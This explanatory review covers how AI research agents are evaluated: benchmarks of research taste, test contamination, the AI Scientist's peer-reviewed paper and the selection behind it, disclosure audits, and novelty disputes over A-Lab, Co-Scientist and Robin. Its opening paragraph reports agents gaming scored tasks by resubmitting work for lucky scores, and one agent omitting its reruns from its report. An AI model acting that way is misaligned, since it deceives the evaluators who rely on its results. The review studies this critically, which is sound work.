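Agents can also cheat when their work is scored. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. One common method was to resubmit the same work to get a higher score by chance, much as the agents had done in Epoch AI's test. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. Sol offers the most useful comparison because it took part in both Epoch AI's test and the shadow evaluation. It left its reruns out of its report to Epoch AI, but in the shadow evaluation it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative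 result. Two runs are weak evidence, but the difference may be due more to the task than to the model, since Epoch AI had given Sol a number to beat.

### Choosing between research proposals

When no score exists, a researcher has to judge ideas before trying them. METR found models weak at a related skill, grading philosophical arguments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) directly tested how well models judge AI safety proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, experienced safety researchers scored them, and models then tried to predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred.

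The researchers often disagreed with one another. Their estimated agreement was 53% before they discussed the proposals. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments made after a discussion and with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs whose two scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale, and agreement on those pairs was 77%.

Claude Fable 5, the best model in the August study, matched the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in 25, so the best of several models could reach 60% by luck. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

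Accuracy seems to depend on whether the two proposals in a pair address the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when they did, models paid too much attention to how well each proposal answered it. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about four of the other 18 right.

Models may therefore have better judgment than the headline figure suggests but apply the wrong standard. A reader commenting on *TASTE* also doubted that the set-up gave enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which experts were right.

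*IdeaTaste* (2026) judges research proposals by what researchers went on to do rather than by expert preference. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which the study compared with papers from 2026. The proposals took up the same tasks and methods as the papers but rarely contained the same concrete plans.

A model's proposals could differ from the researchers' work because it had found something they missed. To check this, experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which came from the AI. The AI proposals did worst on expected success, and those that matched no human paper did worst of all. This suggests that the unusual ideas were mostly weak. But if scientists prefer ideas like their own, as Evans found, experts may underrate a good idea because it is unfamiliar, even when they don't know its source. To find out, someone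 would have to carry out a sample of the unusual proposals.

### How soon the test expires

A hidden answer is useful only until the agent can look it up or a new model has learned it. SDPO became public in January 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was new in July, apparently hadn't learned it, but GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3. Simon Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) compared that model's price with Fable 5.1's the same day, so Fable 5.1 was also out by then. Epoch AI's question therefore remained useful for testing the newest models for between five and eight months. If the models had had internet access, it would have stopped being useful the day the paper appeared. The shadow evaluation on personas is already no longer useful for testing agents with internet access, because the original paper is now public.

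Testers can't always tell when a model has already seen the result it is being tested on. Astra searched for the method by name, which revealed the problem, but another model might use memorized results without any visible sign. Testers can also wrongly conclude that a model has memorized a result. A reader of *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* noticed that it listed a paper from December 2025 as memorized by Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released that October.

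Progress is hard to measure because each question can fairly compare only models released before its answer spread, and the next generation needs a new question. If the new models score 40% where the old ones scored 15%, they may be better researchers, or the new paper may have been easier to match. Using many papers would average out differences in difficulty. *IdeaTaste* can do this because it requires only proposals, and its developers update its leaderboard as new papers appear. It would take far more resources for Epoch AI, which gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours for one method, or for Kirgis and colleagues, who need an unpublished paper's authors to spend days on each review.

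## The AI Scientist: machine-written papers and peer review

Peer review can test a research agent without a hidden answer to check its work against. A developer submits a machine-written paper to a scientific venue, and reviewers judge it as they would any other. The best-known attempt used the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI and its university partners built to take a machine-learning project from idea to finished paper. In 2025, workshop reviewers scored one of its papers above the usual acceptance threshold. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes the system and the test. The system ran on models from 2025 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to what current agents can write, but the questions it raised about peer review still apply.

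### From idea to manuscript

The first version of the AI Scientist needed people to write starting code for every topic. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in the workshop test, which writes its own starting code. People give it a broad topic, and a language model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan of experiments. The model also searches a database of published papers so it can drop ideas too close to earlier work.

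The experiments run in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. At each stage the system writes many versions of its program and arranges them in a tree. If a version crashes, or a vision model finds its graphs unclear, the system marks it as faulty and may try to repair it. It may also build improved versions from those that work. A language model picks the best version to start the next stage. The system also repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. This guards against keeping the best score from nearly identical runs, as agents did in Epoch AI's test.

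The system then fills in a conference paper template from its notes and graphs and searches for work to cite. An automated reviewer writes five reviews following NeurIPS guidelines, and one more pass combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Lu and colleagues checked the automated reviewer against real conference decisions and found it about as accurate as human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66% on papers from 2025. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an experiment in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, but they and the automated reviewer make opposite mistakes.

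| | Accepts a paper that the conference rejected | Rejects a paper that the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A second human committee | 17% | 52% |
| The automated reviewer | 52% | 17% |

At a conference that accepts 32% of submissions, these rates mean that the conference would have accepted only about 43% of the papers the automated reviewer accepts. Lu and colleagues also use the reviewer's scores as evidence that newer models write better papers. That trend is plausible, but scores assigned by a model are the weakest kind of verification.

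### The workshop test

The team submitted three papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop at the 2025 ICLR conference that welcomes negative results. The organizers agreed in advance and told reviewers that some of the 43 submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones.

People chose what to submit. Yamada and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the system had produced about 40 ideas in two batches, but the counts published later are higher, with 25 ideas in basic machine learning and 136 in applied areas. The team picked three of these ideas, and the system wrote 37 manuscripts on them, including 24 for the paper that later succeeded. The team submitted one manuscript for each idea, and nobody edited the text, code or results.

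The accounts differ on how the team chose manuscripts. Yamada and colleagues picked the best manuscript for each idea by its "overall coherence and scientific quality". Lu and colleagues list narrower criteria: whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code ran and did what the paper described, and whether the formatting was correct. The difference matters because choosing for scientific quality means choosing for much the same thing that the reviewers judge.

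One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, averaging 6.33 and placing it roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell below the acceptance threshold. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, so the organizers never made a final decision. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledges that the organizers could still have rejected it. According to Lu and colleagues, the organizers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

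The workshop was fairly easy to get into, accepting 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of three papers had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could have done as well. Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, called its papers "okay but not great".

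Lu and colleagues reviewed all three papers themselves and thought that none was good enough for the main conference. They submitted to no other venue. In 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested two agents on a more ambitious task, producing a full NeurIPS paper, and the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

### What the reviewers missed

The successful paper tested whether a change to training would help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as longer arithmetic expressions. The change penalized large shifts in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty did not help, and the paper reported a negative result.

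Yamada and colleagues examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. This is a serious flaw in a study of generalization, because a network can answer a repeated question correctly from memory. Suppose 57% of the test questions were repeats and the network answered all of them correctly with or without the penalty. A real gain of ten points on new questions would then appear as a gain of about four, so this experiment is weak evidence for the negative result, though the result might be true.

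Yamada and colleagues report no reviewer criticisms about the overlap. The reviewers wanted a better explanation of why the penalty should work, and tests on other kinds of network and more varied tasks. A reader can make these sensible requests without looking at the code.

The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 also seems to have misunderstood the method. They praised "squeezing" the network's hidden state, its running memory of what it has read, but the code applied the penalty to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each input symbol. Yamada and colleagues blame the paper's unclear description, which they thought could mislead readers this way. Another reviewer, who gave it a 6, chose a confidence level meaning they quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

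Human papers get through review with similar faults, and reviewers rarely rerun anyone's code. Decisions are noisy even at a leading conference. In the NeurIPS experiment, the second committee rejected 52% of the papers that the first had accepted. Acceptance at a workshop shows that a few people in the field found the question interesting and the argument plausible. That was a real achievement for a machine-written paper in 2025, but it is weak evidence that the result is correct.

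The problem extends beyond one paper. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, cites a 2025 study by Luo and others that found four kinds of failure in two open-source AI scientist systems: choosing favorable benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and picking results after seeing them. Readers of the finished paper could easily miss all four, and Luo and others needed the logs and code to detect them.

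Mo adds that reviewers of human work rely partly on being able to question the authors, who have reputations to lose. An agent has no reputation, and its explanation of a choice may not match how it made it. This seems right about the agent, but less so about the people who submit its papers, who can answer questions about the work and have reputations to lose.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

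Reviewers also can't see the drafts that developers threw away. Suppose 10% of a system's manuscripts are good enough to pass review. A manuscript picked at random then has a 10% chance. If the developers generate 24 independent manuscripts and can always recognize a good one, their chance of having one to submit is

$$1 - 0.9^{24} \approx 0.92$$

The acceptance rate rises from 10% to 92%, although the system is no better at research.

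Real developers can't choose so well. Suppose they judge drafts about as reliably as the second NeurIPS committee, approving 48% of the good ones and 17% of the bad ones. If they submit a draft they approve of, its chance of being good is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.48}{0.10 \times 0.48 + 0.90 \times 0.17} \approx 0.24$$

So even fairly unreliable judgment more than doubles the acceptance rate. Drafts based on the same idea share its weaknesses, so 24 of them are worth less than 24 independent attempts.

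Lu and colleagues reply that without the filtering, the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with many others, at a higher total cost. Yamada and colleagues compare their role to that of a professor who decides which students' work is ready to submit. They say they wanted to know whether the system could produce at least one paper that would pass review, not how often it does.

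The selection is legitimate for that question, but it limits the claim of autonomy, because deciding which ideas and results deserve attention is a large part of research. Models did poorly at this when Baig and colleagues had them compare safety proposals. The test also doesn't measure how often the system succeeds. Reviewers never saw 34 of the 37 manuscripts, so the share that would have passed could be anywhere from 3% to 95%. Submitting a random sample would have given a fairer estimate, but reviewers would have had to read more bad papers.

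### How much developers disclose

A reader can allow for selection only if the developers report it. The August 2026 audit by Ding and colleagues measured how often developers of research agents release this and other evidence. They searched for work from 2023 to June 2026 using twelve groups of search terms, and added a few older or related systems by hand for comparison. The search returned 144 records, 125 after removing duplicates, and 35 works met their definition of a research agent. They coded 26 of these in detail: 24 runnable systems and two papers that study or discuss such systems.

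One person read each paper in full, along with any released code, and recorded the research stages covered, the level of autonomy, the evaluation method, the files released, the points where people stepped in, any check on novelty, and whether the paper explained how its results were selected.

Of the 24 systems, 83% released code, but only 38% released random seeds or execution traces, the logs of what the system did. Only 38% reported any method of checking that their results were new. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released code runs, so the share of systems with working code may be lower than 83%.

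One of the two 38% figures is less reliable than the other. The second rater, who saw only abstracts, agreed with the first on 60% of the judgments about novelty checks and about selection, far less than on released files. Ding and colleagues treat the novelty and selection rates as showing a direction rather than an exact level. There are only 24 systems, so recoding one changes a rate by about four percentage points.

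The audit also examined closed loops, in which a system uses its results to choose what to do next. Nine systems had or claimed one. Ding and colleagues count a loop as externally validated only if something outside the system, such as a physical measurement, determines whether the next hypothesis changes. Only CAMEO, a materials laboratory system from 2020 that does not use a language model, qualified. Seven loops, including those of both versions of the AI Scientist, were "mechanical", meaning that an internal score or a benchmark triggered the next step. The ninth system's developers claimed a loop but released nothing to show how it worked.

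This rule is strict enough to exclude ChatBattery, a battery-research agent that had a compound made and tested in a real laboratory, because the test came only at the end. A mechanical loop can also produce correct results if its score measures the right thing. In the AI Scientist's case, a better score on overlapping data could have steered the search toward memorization, and nothing in the loop would have corrected it.

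### A checklist for reviewers

Ding and colleagues turn their findings into a list of what a paper about a research agent should report. They measured the first five items and propose the last three.

| What to report | Problem it addresses | Minimum evidence | Systems that report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | Hidden human work | A list of the points | 88% |
| Code | Results nobody can reproduce | A repository that runs | 83% |
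| Seeds or execution traces | Results nobody can reproduce | Enough to rerun the work | 38% |
| How novelty was checked | Old results presented as new | The method and a sampled check | 38% |
| Attempts and selection | Showing only the best result | The number of attempts and the selection rule | 67% |
| Source and strength of the baseline | A weak comparison | Where it came from and how much tuning it got | Not measured |
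| Independence of the reviewer | A system approving its own work | A different evaluator from the generator | Not measured |
| Hypotheses registered in advance | Choosing problems to suit the system | A dated record | Not measured |

A link to a repository has to come with the data, scripts and software environment, and a trace has to include the prompts, tool calls and outputs. A model's own search for similar papers is only weak evidence of novelty.

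The AI Scientist-v2 discloses something under each of the first five items, yet the system's successful paper still had the overlap between training and test data. The list doesn't directly include a check for such leakage, which would be a useful addition. But releasing the code at least lets outsiders find this kind of flaw.

The checklist also relies on developers to count their attempts honestly and accurately. The reported number of ideas behind the workshop papers rose from about 40 to 161 between two accounts by largely the same people. Mo proposes that research software should automatically record prompts, outputs and decisions as the work proceeds. This would produce the provenance record that King asks for, and nobody would have to reconstruct the count afterwards.

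### Certifying the content instead of the author

Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, start from the opposite assumption, that journals cannot rely on disclosure, because authors who disclose AI use risk stigma and gain nothing. (This Lu is not the first author of the *Nature* paper.) They cite an analysis of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which about 0.1% disclosed AI use, although 70% of journals required disclosure.

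Their proposal separates two judgments that publication has always combined: that the work is sound, and that a person made a real contribution to it. Reviewers would first judge quality as they do now, regardless of who or what wrote the paper. They would then grade the contribution by whether the best automated system of the day could have produced it:

- **A:** an automated system could have reached it from the existing literature.
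- **B:** it needed human judgment at identifiable points, such as noticing that a surprising result came from a flaw in the data.
- **C:** it needed somebody to question what the field took for granted, which current systems cannot do reliably.

The grade describes the kind of thinking involved, so a grade A paper can still be very valuable. Each field would regularly run the best systems on agreed problems and publish their top results in reserved slots, so that reviewers have something to compare against. Authors could submit automated work without pretending a person wrote it.

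The proposal handles credit better than the checklist because a reviewer can compare a paper with what machines have already produced, even if the author conceals how much a machine helped. But the published examples would be the best of many attempts, so they wouldn't show how reliably a system produces work of that quality. The grades would also become outdated quickly, which is why the proposal ties each one to the technology available when the paper was submitted.

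The proposal is much weaker on correctness. *Rethinking Publication* argues that if reviewers mistake a machine's work for a human breakthrough, science suffers no harm because the knowledge is still valid. That follows only if the first judgment, of quality, is reliable. The AI Scientist's workshop paper would probably get grade A for its contribution, and ordinary review would still miss the overlapping data. The proposal's trial doesn't test this, because it consists of two invented submissions whose quality is assumed to be sound.

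The two approaches could be combined, with the checklist supplying evidence for judging quality and the grades recording the human contribution. Somebody would still have to inspect the evidence, and reviewers are already short of time. Mo suggests automatic checks for every paper, human inspection of a random sample and of anything suspicious, and a full review where the stakes are high. A search for duplicates between training and test data takes little enough compute to be run on every paper.

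## Laboratory discoveries: A-Lab, Co-Scientist and Robin

Laboratory work is harder to check from a desk than a machine-learning paper, where an automatic search can find duplicated data. The result is a physical sample, such as a powder or a dish of cells, and outsiders have only the measurements and whatever record the laboratory kept. Adam, the robot that ran yeast experiments and whose discovery King's group published in 2009, kept an unusually good record. It logged its hypotheses and their provenance in machine-readable form, which Ding and colleagues think made every claim auditable.

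Three later systems, A-Lab, Co-Scientist and Robin, worked on more ambitious problems, and the results were published in *Nature*. People have disputed whether each result was new.

### How A-Lab makes a compound

A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that a group at Berkeley built to make inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) first reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. After other chemists objected, the researchers corrected the article, which now reports 36 compounds out of 57 targets.

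People chose the targets from the Materials Project, a database of calculated compounds. They took compounds marked as theoretical and predicted to be stable or nearly so, then removed any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 would survive in air. The final list contains 57 whose ingredients were easy to get.

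A-Lab then chose the recipes. One model chose ingredients used to make known materials similar to the target, and another predicted the temperature for heating them. Robots mixed the powders, heated them, ground up the product and measured it with X-rays. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm worked out which intermediate compounds had formed and looked for ingredients that would avoid producing the unhelpful compounds.

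For example, the first recipe for the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ produced two intermediates that could release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom when they turned into the target. A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate that could release 77 thousandths, and the yield rose by about 70%.

This learning step improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to produce at all. But 30 of the 36 successes came from recipes modeled on the literature. A-Lab tried 353 recipes in total, and about 30% worked. People refilled the ingredients, cleaned the sample holders and fixed hardware faults.

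### Order, disorder and X-rays

A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks can identify the crystal. A-Lab identified its products with a neural network that its developers had trained on simulated patterns. The network made each prediction 100 times, with a random half of its connections switched off each time, and A-Lab used the most frequent answer. A second program then checked that answer by Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed structure would give and adjusts the structure until the pattern fits the measurement as well as possible.

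The problem began with the structures on the target list. The Materials Project describes every compound as ordered, with each kind of atom in its own fixed places. In many real compounds, two kinds of atom are scattered at random over the same places. A database without disordered compounds can therefore list a known material as a new, ordered one.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, think this happened with about two-thirds of A-Lab's successes. One was Mg₃NiO₄, which people had finished by hand after A-Lab failed to make it. If its magnesium and nickel atoms were ordered as predicted, the X-ray pattern would have an extra peak near 21 degrees, and there was none. The spacing of the atoms also gave a simpler explanation. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and the width of the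 repeating unit in the crystal changes steadily from 4.214 ångströms for the pure magnesium compound to 4.172 for the pure nickel one. The sample measured 4.203, so the share of nickel in a random mixture would be

$$x = \frac{4.214 - 4.203}{4.214 - 4.172} \approx 0.26$$

That is about one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms, the same proportion as in the recipe. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

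In other compounds, X-rays can't reliably distinguish an ordered arrangement of tin and antimony from a random one, because the two elements have almost the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally. A-Lab reported five lead-antimony compounds of this general type, but chemists had already described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error in the 36 compounds that A-Lab's developers had originally classed as full successes:

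| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fitted the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The developers fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing showed the predicted order, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The identification was right, but the compound was already known | 3 |

Some compounds had several of these problems, and only CaFe₂P₂O₉ had none. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and they don't claim that their fits are definitive. But their main complaint, which doesn't depend on the exact fits, is that A-Lab looked for evidence that its target was present without properly ruling out known compounds that would explain the same pattern.

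### What the correction changed

In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues replied that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also removed one target, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. The same kind of contamination occurs in benchmarks, and this case shows that it can also affect a robotic lab that makes real materials.

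| | Original article | Corrected article |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Successes that A-Lab reported | 41 | 40 |
| Successes that people confirmed by hand | Not given | 36 |
| Inconclusive | Not given | 4 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |

Referees reviewed the new analysis after publication. The 36 confirmed compounds differ from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined. The Leeman set included two compounds that people had finished by hand and left out seven that made up less than half of their samples. A summary line on the corrected article still credits A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

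The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the sample contains it in either ordered or partly disordered form. By that rule, making a well-known random mixture can count as a success even though it isn't a discovery. In the corrected article, they acknowledge that other chemists had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets.

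The claim about A-Lab's autonomy held up much better than the claim about originality. A laboratory that can work out how to make a compound without having seen its recipe is useful, even if somebody has made the compound before. The automatic X-ray analysis was adequate for deciding which recipe to try next, but not for announcing a discovery, which would normally take a purer sample, a separate measurement of its chemical composition and a serious attempt to explain the data with known materials.

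*Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* (Juelsholt, 2025) describes the same difficulty that A-Lab had with another system, MatterGen, Microsoft's tool for predicting materials. MatterGen proposed an ordered compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, but the material chemists then made was disordered.

### Co-Scientist and leukemia drugs

Google's Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0, proposes hypotheses and leaves the experiments to people. A scientist gives it a research goal. Some agents then write hypotheses, while others search the literature and criticize the hypotheses, which compete in a tournament of simulated debates. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested it on three biomedical problems.

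The first was to find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers chose the disease. Co-Scientist proposed and ranked candidates, and oncologists picked five of its top 30 to test in the laboratory. Three slowed the growth of leukemia cells.

For a harder test, the researchers asked for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukemia, even in the laboratory. Experts again selected three drugs from the list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. The researchers measured its IC50, the concentration that cuts growth by half, in four leukemia cell lines. Their control was TK6, a line of blood cells without leukemia. A good drug would have a low IC50 in the cancer cells and a much higher one in the control.

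| Cells | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Control's IC50 divided by this one |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukemia) | 10 | 18 |
| NOMO-1 (leukemia) | 144 | 1.3 |
| HL-60 (leukemia) | 870 | 0.2 |
| MOLM-13 (leukemia) | 1,750 | 0.1 |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | 1 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold difference for KG-1a and suggest that KIRA6 may work best against primitive, stem-like leukemia cells. That may be right, but two of the four leukemia lines were less sensitive than the noncancerous control cells. A dose that halved the growth of MOLM-13 cells, for example, would harm the control cells even more.

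The experiments also lacked a control for the choice of drugs. Four of the eight single drugs worked in at least one leukemia line, but many compounds slow the growth of cancer cells in a dish, and binimetinib, one of the four, was already used to treat melanoma. To show that Co-Scientist's ranking helped, researchers would have to test the same cells with drugs drawn at random from the same list or chosen by oncologists without Co-Scientist's help.

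Expert ratings don't fill this gap. Biomedical experts ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4 on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist did best, with an average rank of 2.36, but random ranking would give 2.5, so with only 11 goals this hardly shows a preference. Co-Scientist also scored highest for novelty and impact, at 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5.

### A comparison with one expert's choices

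People made some of the choices in the test on liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. Gary Peltz, who studies the disease at Stanford University, asked Co-Scientist for targets among the chemical switches that turn genes on and off. Experts selected three of its top hypotheses, and Co-Scientist identified drugs for them. Peltz's laboratory tested the drugs on organoids, small clusters of human liver cells grown in a dish.

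*AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types of drug reduced scarring. One of the effective drugs, vorinostat, already has US approval for treating a cancer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that Peltz had chosen two other drugs based on his own reading and decades of experience, and neither helped.

This is a better comparison than the leukemia study had, but a very small one. Suppose Co-Scientist were no better than Peltz, and two of the five drugs were simply going to work. The chance that both would be among Co-Scientist's three is

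$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}}{\binom{5}{2}} = \frac{3}{10}$$

A result that would occur by chance three times in ten is encouraging at best. The test also compared Co-Scientist with only one expert, a co-author of the *Nature* paper. Repeating the test with ten specialists and fifty drugs would be expensive, but much cheaper than a clinical trial.

### The bacterial question

Co-Scientist's most famous result involved no new experiment. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years studying a family of DNA elements called cf-PICIs, which carry genes for virulence and antibiotic resistance between bacteria. These elements build their own protein shell, as a virus does, but they have no tail, the part that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The team wanted to know how nearly identical elements had reached many different species. Their experiments showed that the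 elements take tails from various phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and that each kind of tail lets them enter different hosts.

Before publishing this, the researchers put the question to Co-Scientist. Imperial College London's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that they deliberately chose a question they had already answered. Two days later, Co-Scientist gave them five hypotheses, and the one it ranked first matched their finding. Penadés was so surprised that he wrote to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google confirmed that it did not.

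The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that nobody had published the hypothesis. This is true of the full hypothesis, but the team had published a 2023 paper on how these elements take phage tails, and Co-Scientist had that paper. At the time, the researchers believed that an element could take a tail only from a phage infecting the same cell. They later found that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell, which is how it gets tails that fit other species.

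Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits," and he credits Co-Scientist with putting them together. Gottweis and colleagues maintain that it reached the hypothesis independently, from minimal background information. That information included a large part of the answer, though it may well have been brief.

Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked the restriction in the 2023 paper that had held the researchers back. Ignoring an assumption can be very valuable in research, but only if the system does so more often when the assumption is wrong than when it is right, and one success can't show that it does.

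To help settle how much of the idea was Co-Scientist's own, researchers could ask the same question without the 2023 paper, using a model whose training data ended before the paper appeared. If the model still ranked stolen tails first, the case for originality would be much stronger. Researchers could also give the paper and the question to biologists outside the field and count how many suggested the same mechanism.

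Co-Scientist's two days and the Imperial team's decade also covered different work. The years at Imperial included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was true, whereas Co-Scientist produced five hypotheses that somebody would still have had to test. The insight might still have saved the team years, as Google DeepMind says. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of work in the researchers' laboratories.

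### Robin and macular degeneration

FutureHouse, an organization that builds AI agents for science, gave its system Robin a larger share of the research cycle. Robin also analyzes experimental results and uses them to decide what to test next. In *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) describe applying Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness.

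After FutureHouse had chosen the disease, Robin reviewed the literature and suggested looking for drugs that increase phagocytosis, the process by which a layer of cells behind the retina swallows and clears away debris. Robin then evaluated candidate drugs, and people tested ten of them on cells in culture. Robin found in the data that one of the ten, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called Rho-kinase (ROCK), increased phagocytosis.

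Robin next proposed measuring which genes the drug had made more active. People ran the experiment, and Robin's analysis picked out ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from the cells. Robin also used the first round of results to suggest a second set of drugs. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors already use for glaucoma.

Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* notes that the system repeats its data analysis in several independent runs and looks for a consensus. That should catch chance errors, but not a mistake that every run shares. The natural control in these experiments is the same kind of cells without the drug. FutureHouse's announcement doesn't describe the control or give the size of the increase, so readers can't judge the strength of the effect from it alone.

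FutureHouse says Robin produced all the hypotheses, choices of experiment, data analyses and main figures, while people did the physical work. This is a strong claim to autonomy, and more specific than Google's claim for Co-Scientist, where experts sorted the candidates before any test. The *Nature* abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), calls the approach "semi-autonomous". In biology, physical work includes many small decisions about how to grow and handle cells, and any of them can cause an experiment to fail.

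Originality is harder to establish. When FutureHouse announced the result in May 2025, some people on social media called the idea obvious in retrospect, since ROCK inhibitors were already used in the eye. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse replied that, as far as it knew, nobody had proposed them for dry macular degeneration, and that it would have been very hard to reach the idea without its agents. Andrew White of FutureHouse welcomed the criticism as a sign that people found the idea believable. FutureHouse also conceded that the discovery was not comparable to "move 37", a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo.

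An idea can seem obvious in hindsight and still be new, so the social media remarks don't refute FutureHouse. But its reply depends on not having found an earlier proposal, and a single overlooked paper would overturn it. In its May 2026 update, FutureHouse makes its explicit claim of novelty for a different drug, KL001, which Robin proposed as a way to increase phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm.

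### New in what respect?

These disputes are hard to settle partly because a result can be new when described narrowly and old when described broadly.

| Result | What people already knew | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄ | Magnesium and nickel oxides mix in any proportion | An ordered arrangement of the atoms, for which there was no evidence |
| Co-Scientist's KIRA6 | Researchers had explored the drug's target, the protein IRE1α, in this leukemia | The use of this particular drug |
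| Co-Scientist's bacterial hypothesis | The elements take tails from phages | Tails from different phages carry them into other species |
| Robin's ripasudil | The drug treats glaucoma | The use of ROCK inhibitors for dry macular degeneration |

Co-Scientist handled this fairly well with KIRA6. Its own review cited the earlier work on IRE1α and rated the hypothesis as moderately novel. A developer who reports only that "no one had proposed this drug for this disease" leaves out how close earlier work had come, which is what a reader most needs to know.

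A novelty check also depends on the literature it searches. Co-Scientist relies on open-access publications, so it can miss that an idea has already appeared in a paper behind a paywall. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the system has access to few negative results. It might therefore propose an experiment that several laboratories have tried and abandoned without publishing. A-Lab's developers searched tens of thousands of publications and still missed earlier reports of their targets.

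The most useful check would be for specialists to look for the closest earlier work before the experiment, including in paywalled journals and patents, and publish what they find beside the claim. They should search separately for the drug, its target, the strategy and the disease. If they search after the experiment, they may see hints of the answer everywhere in older papers because they already know it. Few developers do anything like this, and most of the research systems that Ding and colleagues audited reported no novelty check.

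### From a dish of cells to a patient

Reports of these systems often fail to distinguish between a plausible hypothesis, an effect in the laboratory and a benefit to patients. A heading in FutureHouse's 2025 announcement called ripasudil a "novel dAMD treatment", although the evidence came from cells. The abstract of the later *Nature* paper used the more cautious phrase "promising therapeutic candidates". A press release on Nature Asia's website says that Robin's proposed treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

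Each step can fail even if the previous one succeeded. Oncologists found pravastatin plausible enough to choose from Co-Scientist's list, but it did not show the effect on leukemia cells that three of the other drugs did. Binimetinib passed the laboratory test easily, with an IC50 as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the leukemia lines and a much higher one in the control. But it had done little for leukemia patients in an earlier phase II trial.

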